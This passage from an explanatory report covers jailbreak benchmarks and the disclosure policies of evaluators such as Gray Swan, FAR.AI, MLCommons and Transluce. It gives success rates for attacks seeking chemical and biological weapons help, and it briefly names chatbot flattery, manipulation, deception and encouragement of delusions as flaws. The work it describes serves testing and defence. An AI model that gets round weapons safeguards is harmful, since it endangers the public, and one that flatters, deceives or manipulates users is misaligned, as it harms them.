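The grader's published error rates are hard to reconcile with these results. In a sample labelled by people, it marked 37.9 per cent of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of answers in the whole benchmark, even if every answer was safe, but it flagged less than half that share. The sample probably contained a higher proportion of answers that were difficult to judge. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the percentages as precise and rely more on the models' relative grades.

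Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has the newest figures of the three. They show how often attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeed.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A success rate per attempt doesn't measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 attacks on each of two models. On model A, three attacks always work and the others never do. On model B, every attack works 3 per cent of the time. Both models score 3 per cent, but only model A has a reliable jailbreak that people could share.

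Gray Swan gets its attacks from contests, so its collection can keep up with what skilled people are trying. In its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024.

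### Why a benchmark doesn't fit the patch model

Maple and colleagues argue that disclosing benchmark results differs from disclosing an ordinary software flaw, because a benchmark publicly compares systems rather than reporting a single defect. Publishing its attacks after a repair would let developers train their models on those exact prompts, and the models could then score well without becoming safer in general. Developers also can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so it may never be safe to publish attacks on such models.

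MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice and treated each decision to publish as irreversible. It has not published any model's results by subject, because it can't yet give proper margins of error. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects to keep publishing only the average across all models, even after it can give those margins. But child-safety experts said that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons plans to do so later.

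FAR.AI has published a separate attack cost for each model and type of weapon, a breakdown that MLCommons withholds. These figures give attackers little help in choosing a model, because someone willing to spend $100 on an attack could also try all four. Governments and corporate buyers of AI systems cannot compare the models so easily, and FAR.AI hopes the comparison will push developers with weaker defences to adopt those their competitors already use.

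FAR.AI also warned the companies by sending them an unredacted report before publication. It tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, so SpaceXAI had at most 16 days to act on the report.

### Transluce's rules for giving notice

Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, sorts flaws by whether early warning would reduce harm. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that nearly everyone agrees is undesirable, that would meaningfully help malicious people cause harm in the near term, and for which a specific repair is feasible. Most weaknesses in safeguards don't qualify, but the policy includes the worst, such as universal jailbreaks and serious failures involving biology or cyberattacks.

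Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability first, and may also tell other companies whose models could have the same flaw. It will usually publish within 60 days of notifying the developer, and will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to repair the flaw.

Most other faults, including flattery, manipulation, deception and harm to users' mental health, count as behavioural flaws. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any notice. It considers whether a repair exists, whether the company is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect people. For example, if a chatbot encourages users' delusions, publishing at once lets people choose a safer product and gives attackers almost nothing.

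The categories may be hard to tell apart. The policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but the definition requires a vulnerability to have a specific repair, and companies dispute whether such jailbreaks have one.

The policy has five exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when nobody can repair the flaw.
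- It may keep back some of its attacks so that it can later check whether a repair works in general.
- It may give no notice to companies that offer researchers no safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against them.
- A non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following the policy.
- It may remove personal information.

The exception for uncooperative companies gives them a reason to adopt safe harbours. It could also put their users at risk, because a company that never hears about a flaw can't repair it before attackers read about it. The exception for non-disclosure agreements matters because evaluators often need a company's permission to see how its safeguards work, and the company can set conditions in return.

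Transluce wrote the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, says its own principles build on the same standard.

### Checking a score without the attacks

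Secrecy keeps dangerous prompts away from attackers and keeps a test useful for longer. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because companies tend to block widely shared prompts. But when an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer can record every attack. This is one reason MLCommons chose models it could run without sending its prompts to their developers.

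Because the attacks are secret, outsiders can't reproduce the scores. They can still check the published method, as with the MLCommons grader's error rates, but they can't look at the answers to find out what went wrong. Sometimes they wouldn't even know that something had gone wrong. Maple and colleagues discovered after testing that one of their eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped to write the prompts for one attack and to choose the attacks' settings, which may have made it look weaker than it is. Outsiders couldn't have spotted this mistake if the team hadn't reported it.

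Independence matters more when readers can't check a score themselves. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both work with companies whose models they rate. That is a good reason to let someone else check their scores, though it doesn't show that the scores are biased.

Most evaluators try to solve the problem by giving different readers different amounts of detail. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, gives the public its method, scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts, while peer reviewers and affected companies can see the full transcripts in confidence. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers who apply. MLCommons keeps its full records for authorised auditors, though the only outside check it describes so far is a member organisation's review of the attack code.

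Government and industry bodies give similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to document their methods openly but withhold details that could enable misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biosafety tests proposes three levels of reporting and warns that even a general account can draw attention to ways of misusing AI.

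When access to the records is restricted, an evaluator could change them before showing them to an auditor. Schwarz offers reviewers and affected companies a cryptographic commitment to guard against this. Typically, the evaluator runs the archive of records through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and hands over only the fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the attacks from the fingerprint, but changing a single character in the archive would produce a different fingerprint. An auditor who later receives the archive can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the records have not changed.

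A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the records were complete or correct when the evaluator fingerprinted them. Someone could have left out inconvenient results beforehand. Evaluators could reduce this risk by committing to their attacks before testing, so that they couldn't choose attacks after seeing which models each one broke.

Another evaluator can also repeat the comparison with different secret attacks. Barton-Cooper's private jailbreak and FAR.AI's attacks both worked far better on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on recent Claude models. This agreement makes it less likely that an unusual choice of prompts produced either result, even though no outsider has seen both sets of prompts. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a programme to evaluate AI models on blind datasets (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). If the programme tests safeguards against jailbreaks,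 it could provide another comparison without anyone publishing an attack.
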